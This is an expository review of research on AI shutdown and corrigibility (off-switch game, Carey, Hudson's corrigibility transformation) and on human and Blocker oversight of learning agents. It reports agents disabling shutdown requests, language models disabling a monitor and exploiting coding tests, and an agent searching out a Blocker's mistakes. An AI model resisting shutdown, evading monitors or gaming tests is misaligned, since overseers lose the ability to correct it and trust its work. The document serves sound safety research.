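*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives an order from a human in each of many rounds. The robot either obeys or does something else, and it uses the orders to learn what the human wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. In simulations with a human who made mistakes, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the correct orders. Critics use the term "fully updated deference" for the underlying problem, which is that the robot gains nothing by asking once it has learned all it can from the human.

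Disobeying does no harm if the robot has learned the right preferences, since it then disobeys only mistaken orders. But people most need an off switch when a robot is confident and wrong, and that confidence removes its reason to respect the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's choice is the only source of information about U in their game. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself. In the first example, deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time yields 5.5. A robot that could find out the sign of U without the human would get 6 minus the utility it lost in finding out, so it would bypass the human if that loss were below 0.5.

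Milli and colleagues suggest ways to make a robot err on the side of obedience. It can act on whichever preferences make the human's orders so far most probable. Such a robot obeys the first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of the human's preferences would. It can also use a model with extra features that people might care about, because irrelevant features make a robot obey more than it should, while missing features make it obey less. A robot that acts on the most probable preferences should nearly always obey the first order, so an early disagreement can also warn it that its model is missing something. These measures make the robot more cautious while it learns, but they don't give a confident robot a new reason to defer.

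### What if the robot's model is wrong?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one sign error can remove a robot's motive to obey. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. The robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. A programming error has changed the minus to a plus in one robot in ten.

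The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it expects the risky option to yield either 2 or 54. Nothing the human tells it about θ can make the safe option or shutdown look better, so it ignores an order to shut down. When θ = 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of cases, which makes the average loss across all cases 2.5, in a game that can yield at most 2. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because it assumes the robot reasons from a correct model.

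Carey then makes the shutdown order override the robot's own decision. The human can now get an average of 0.9, but the average becomes negative again if the robot can take a route that avoids the button. Compensating the robot for being shut down, as in the indifference proposals, works only if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off. If the robot gains even slightly by avoiding it, perhaps by reusing the button's hardware, it will do so. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on something easier to get right than a whole model of human values, such as one small, verified module.

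*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, reports that no algorithm had yet given a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

### How much must the robot care?

The off-switch game assumes that the robot already aims at human utility. Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. Conitzer (2026) adds in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may misjudge when to shut a system down, or may delay the shutdown because they are benefiting from the system.

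How serious the shutdown problem is depends on what the off switch is for. Thorstad proposes a less demanding version for arguments about existential risk. The agent needs to obey shutdown requests, and not prevent them, only when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Otherwise it should pursue its goals competently, and it may even encourage people to shut it down. An agent could meet this standard without sharing human goals exactly, because an urgent request to stop is evidence of a disaster that would set back most goals.

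Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001, so acting is worth about 9 on average. The human asks it to stop in 99% of the disastrous cases and, by mistake, in 1% of the others. After a request, the probability of disaster is about 9%, and continuing is worth about −81. The robot should therefore stop, even though mistaken requests are about ten times as common as disasters. It also has no reason to block requests in advance, since deferring to the human is worth about 9.9, compared with about 9 for acting regardless.

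Thorstad's argument is a good reply to the objection that no robot will share human values perfectly, but it requires the robot to recognise a catastrophe as bad and to believe that people can see one coming. It doesn't apply to Carey's faulty robot, which values the disaster as good and so has no reason to treat a request to stop as bad news.

### A motive that works for other goals

Some researchers try to give agents a reason to leave the off switch alone that doesn't depend on human values. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so that they will not give anything up to postpone shutdown. Thorstad objects that such agents will also pass up longer trajectories in which they could do more good. Conitzer builds on Goldstein and Robinson's idea of an AI whose goal is to be shut down, and considers putting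 the off switch behind a deliberately weak barrier. An AI with any worrying capability could break through the barrier and reach the switch. One of Conitzer's concerns is that developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the barrier.

Hudson's corrigibility transformation starts from nearly any goal G and changes how the agent receives reward. Every action now includes a decision to refuse updates, written a₀, or accept them, written a₁. An update can be a shutdown or a change of goal, and refusing one costs nothing. The new reward is

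R(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ·[i = 1]

Q_G(s, a₀) is the Q-value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates. The last term adds a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and its discount factor is 0, so it gains nothing by surviving to collect later rewards. It can still act sensibly over the long term because the Q-value already accounts for later consequences.

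In the off-switch gridworld, for example, the agent can walk straight to the target or first make a detour to disable shutdown requests. With invented values and δ = 1, the transformation works like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight there, refuse shutdown | 20 | 20 |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 18 | 18 |
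| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 18 | 19 |
| Walk straight there, accept shutdown | 2 | 21 |

The agent gains nothing from the detour when it can refuse without loss, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. Hudson proves that the transformed agent does as well as the original up to the first update request. The proof assumes that preserving the original goal is not itself part of that goal, and that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has.

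Hudson tested this in an extended version of that gridworld, training each kind of agent 64 times. One tile on the route sent an authorised shutdown request 90% of the time. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one version of the environment and 92% in the other. Four other kinds of agent accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs: one with ordinary training, one given a small reward for shutting down, one given a large reward, and one that could not refuse. This last agent instead disabled the authorised requests in 63% of runs in one version and 80% in the other.

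The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. All the agents began by practising routes on which they refused shutdown. Even the agent offered 128 points for shutting down and only 32 for reaching the target rarely accepted shutdown, so it had evidently not learned the policy its rewards favoured. In a second test, agents rewarded for picking fruit could accept an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted 98% of updates, and an agent with a large reward for updating accepted 96%. The second agent's main fault was that it sometimes ignored nearby ripe fruit to pursue the fruit that would trigger an update.

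Hudson also described the transformed goal in prompts to three language models. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases under the original goal and 1% under the transformed one. They still tried to exploit the tests about 92% of the time, so the prompt made them accept shutdown without making them more honest about the task. The experiment didn't test what training on the transformed reward would do.

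The transformation also gives the agent a working way to refuse updates and relies on the bonus to stop the agent from using it. It discourages other ways of blocking updates only if they reduce the agent's reward. If the detour in the table didn't reduce reward, the agent would have no reason to prefer the direct route, so Hudson says designers must ensure that disrupting the update system loses the agent at least a little reward. If blocking updates happened to help with the original task, the transformed agent would block them, just as Carey's robot avoids the button when it can reuse the hardware.

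## Can human blocking prevent every catastrophe during training?

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs assume that an agent can try everything, even driving off a cliff. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) set the stricter goal of having an agent learn its task without taking a single catastrophic action. They define a catastrophic action as one the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive very slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

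Trial and error alone cannot meet this goal. Most of the agents described so far are model-free, meaning they learn from rewards without a model that predicts the effects of their actions. Until such an agent has hit a pedestrian, or done something similar, its data contains no evidence that this action is worse than any other untried one. A huge penalty doesn't help, because the agent receives it only after the harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the same point about learning algorithms in general, arguing that those that work by trial and error must assume every mistake can be repaired.

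Saunders and colleagues consider two ways to avoid this problem. An agent could make its mistakes in a simulator, but nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The agent could also start by imitating a human, but an imperfect copy can still act dangerously, and further reinforcement learning can introduce new dangerous behavior. The researchers therefore put a person between the agent and its environment.

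### From a human overseer to a Blocker

The scheme has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the human inspects it before it takes effect.
2. If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action to the environment instead and replaces the reward with a penalty.
3. The software records the situation, the proposed action and whether the human blocked it.
4. The researchers use these records to train a Blocker, a classifier that imitates the human's decisions.
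5. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, the human leaves and the Blocker oversees the agent for good.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Blocking a safe action only slows the agent's learning, but the scheme fails if the Blocker misses a catastrophic one. The researchers can therefore start with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raise it only until the agent can learn the task.

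Penalizing an agent for blocked actions is nearly the opposite of safe interruptibility, where the agent should learn nothing from an interruption. The penalty is meant to teach the agent to avoid being blocked, which is what its designers want as long as the agent can do so only by choosing safer actions.

The environment also has to move slowly enough for a person to react. Researchers can slow down a computer task, but that slows the agent's learning too.

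### Three Atari games

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

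Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame for about 4.5 hours with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. In Pong it replaced every blocked move with "up", and in Space Invaders it let the agent make the same move without firing. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again.

Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but that still amounts to about 100 deaths per million frames.

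The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to agents with other designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Road Runner Blocker was harder to get right. Its first version kept deaths low for about 16 million frames, but they then rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Because of a quirk in the scoring, the agent could earn more points by losing a life, and it had found a way to do this in a situation unlike those in the Blocker's training data. When an agent earns more reward by causing a catastrophe, its ordinary exploration becomes a search for the Blocker's mistakes.

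The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames used to train this Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. A check against held-back records could easily miss both problems, because those records come from the same stage of training and the same fallible overseer.

### Why the Blocker has to stay

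Saunders and colleagues compared their scheme with an agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them after the human left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

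The researchers suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. ("Catastrophic" here refers to the loss of knowledge, not to catastrophic actions.) An agent that stays out of the forbidden zone stops receiving examples of how bad the zone is, while training on the rest of the game keeps changing the same network. Eventually the agent tries the zone again and has to relearn to avoid it.

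Another possible cause was that the agent picked its actions partly at random. To separate the two causes, the researchers counted how many catastrophes an agent with a Blocker attempted per episode of Pong, with learning on or off and with random or fixed choices.

| How the agent chooses | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
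| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning cut the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions by three quarters, and removing the randomness as well cut them to zero. Removing only the randomness increased the attempts, so randomness cannot be the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that still has something to learn must keep its learning on, so it needs a Blocker throughout training.

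### A careful agent costs more to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

total time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such attempts. The overseer's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

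The ratio was low only because an untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to stay out, and the ratio rose to about 100,000. If the human had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, they would have needed 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break, just to teach the Blocker to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

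A safer agent therefore makes its overseer's classifier slower to train, and the scheme's penalties slow it further because each one teaches the agent to supply fewer examples. In Space Invaders, for example, once the human had blocked the agent for shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

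Dangers that are hard to reach have the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall from, so a person would have to watch for at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale to such games, let alone more complicated environments.

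### Agents that look ahead

They suggested several remedies. Blockers could learn from fewer examples, perhaps with help from human explanations of why an action is catastrophic. The human could take breaks while the agent is in familiar or safe territory, though the program that calls the human back must never miss a new danger. Agents could also learn faster, but this might increase the human time needed, because they would soon stop attempting the catastrophes that the blocker learns from. An agent that sought out dangers early, under supervision, would reduce that time. A model-based agent, which learns to predict the results of its actions, might recognise a catastrophe it has never caused.

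*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tested the last idea in two small gridworlds, one with fire as the catastrophe and one with water. The agent spent 200 episodes learning a model of the grid. For 150 of these it also used the model to plan, simulating random sequences of actions and taking the first step of the best one. An ordinary policy-gradient agent then got a head start from the successful runs and trained for another 1,000 episodes. A human blocked actions for up to 1,000 steps before a Blocker took over. The table gives the number of catastrophes during training.

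| Agent | Fire, no Blocker | Fire, with Blocker | Water, no Blocker | Water, with Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

The combination worked best, but the agent still fell into the water 22 times, which is too many if even one fall is unacceptable. On held-back data from the water task, the Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the model-based agent's behaviour had caught every catastrophic action. That test can't have been very precise, since a Blocker trained on 500 steps also caught 100%, while one trained on 750 steps caught only 92%. Prakash and colleagues also acknowledge that it is very hard to train a Blocker for states the agent has never encountered.

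Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used prediction to deal with catastrophes that nobody can avoid at the last moment. In one task, a puck slides towards a target and must not enter a forbidden area. The puck can take 13 steps to stop from full speed, so a Blocker that checks only the next move reacts too late. Their agent predicts where its policy will take it over the next several steps. If the Blocker rates any of those steps as too dangerous, a planner takes over and steers away.

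This nearly eliminated catastrophes in the puck task, but not in harder tasks with a simulated arm and a four-legged robot. A version of the 2017 scheme with the same Blocker and planner, but no lookahead, could protect the puck only when the puck could stop immediately.

The labour formula still applied to the experiments by Xu and colleagues, who needed about 3 hours of labelling for the puck and the arm and 5 for the four-legged robot, at only 0.1 seconds per label. To keep the time this short, they hid the penalties for catastrophes while the human was watching, so that the agent would not quickly learn to avoid the obstacle, and sometimes started the agent near it. This is harmless in a simulator, but with a real machine it would give the overseer many more dangerous moves to catch and more chances to miss one.

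### Learning from takeovers on real robots

Most later research on human intervention aims instead to teach robots faster. The human takes over the controls and shows the robot what to do, and nobody expects zero failures. In an early example, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform (*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*). A person had to watch the drone throughout. After 20 episodes, half of them demonstrations and half takeovers, it landed successfully about 90% of the time, compared with 76% for demonstrations alone.

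*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to real robot arms. The system feeds human corrections into an off-policy algorithm, and after 1 to 2.5 hours of training it succeeds almost every time at tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard. It relies on the arm's low-level controller for safety, and that controller must be safe enough for the agent to explore with random actions.

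*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) replaces the reward entirely with human takeovers. When a person overrides the robot, training pushes the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. A delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor in 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of supervision. In tests without a supervisor, it stopped in all 20 trials when a person suddenly appeared, and got past a person walking around it in 18 of 20. A robot trained only to copy demonstrations succeeded in 12 and 9 of these trials, respectively.

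The difference in aims is clearest in the instructions to operators. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator completes the task for the robot in the first few episodes. After that, if the robot wanders far off course, the operator should leave it alone until time runs out, because the robot often learns more from exploring within safe limits than from frequent help. An overseer who must prevent catastrophes can hold back like this only if something else enforces those limits.

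Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, make more use of each takeover. During training, an operator pressed a pedal to take control of a robot hand when it was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. A model learned to predict these takeovers, and training steered the hand away from states where one was likely. The hand's success rate without human help was 15 to 30 percentage points higher than that of a version without the model. For example, it picked up an irregular Lego object in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 of 30. In a drawer-opening task, the share of steps under human control at the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. The evidence comes from one operator, who knew which method was running, and one training run per method and task.

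They excluded the predicted takeovers from the robot's estimates of future reward because a takeover reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger. The robot therefore learns from interventions, as Saunders and colleagues intended, while addressing Orseau and Armstrong's concern about counting interventions as part of the task's value.

Other researchers automate the help. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on five tasks with a real robot arm. The system can hand control to a program that steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, or to one that follows a plan for the task. Humans controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under the method of Luo and colleagues, and average success rose from 83.67% to 89.67%. But humans and helper programs together still controlled 56% of the steps. The system spared people routine corrections,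 but a person still stood by to override the robot if it became unsafe.

In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to take over when it had stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. These takeovers would make poor training data for a Blocker, because a classifier trained on them would partly learn to recognise a stuck robot. The number of takeovers is also a poor measure of safety. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that it can fall while failures increase.

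In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) come closer to the original goal by trying to reduce the failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken glass. Before a real robot arm begins to practise, they train a model to predict failures a few steps ahead and a separate recovery policy to steer away from them. The recovery policy takes over whenever the predicted risk is too high. Both stay fixed while the arm learns, so later training cannot erase what they learned. This cut such failures by 73.1% on average over three tasks and improved performance by 11.3%. But training the model required recorded examples of failures, which researchers can collect when the failure is a broken object but not when it is a car hitting a pedestrian.
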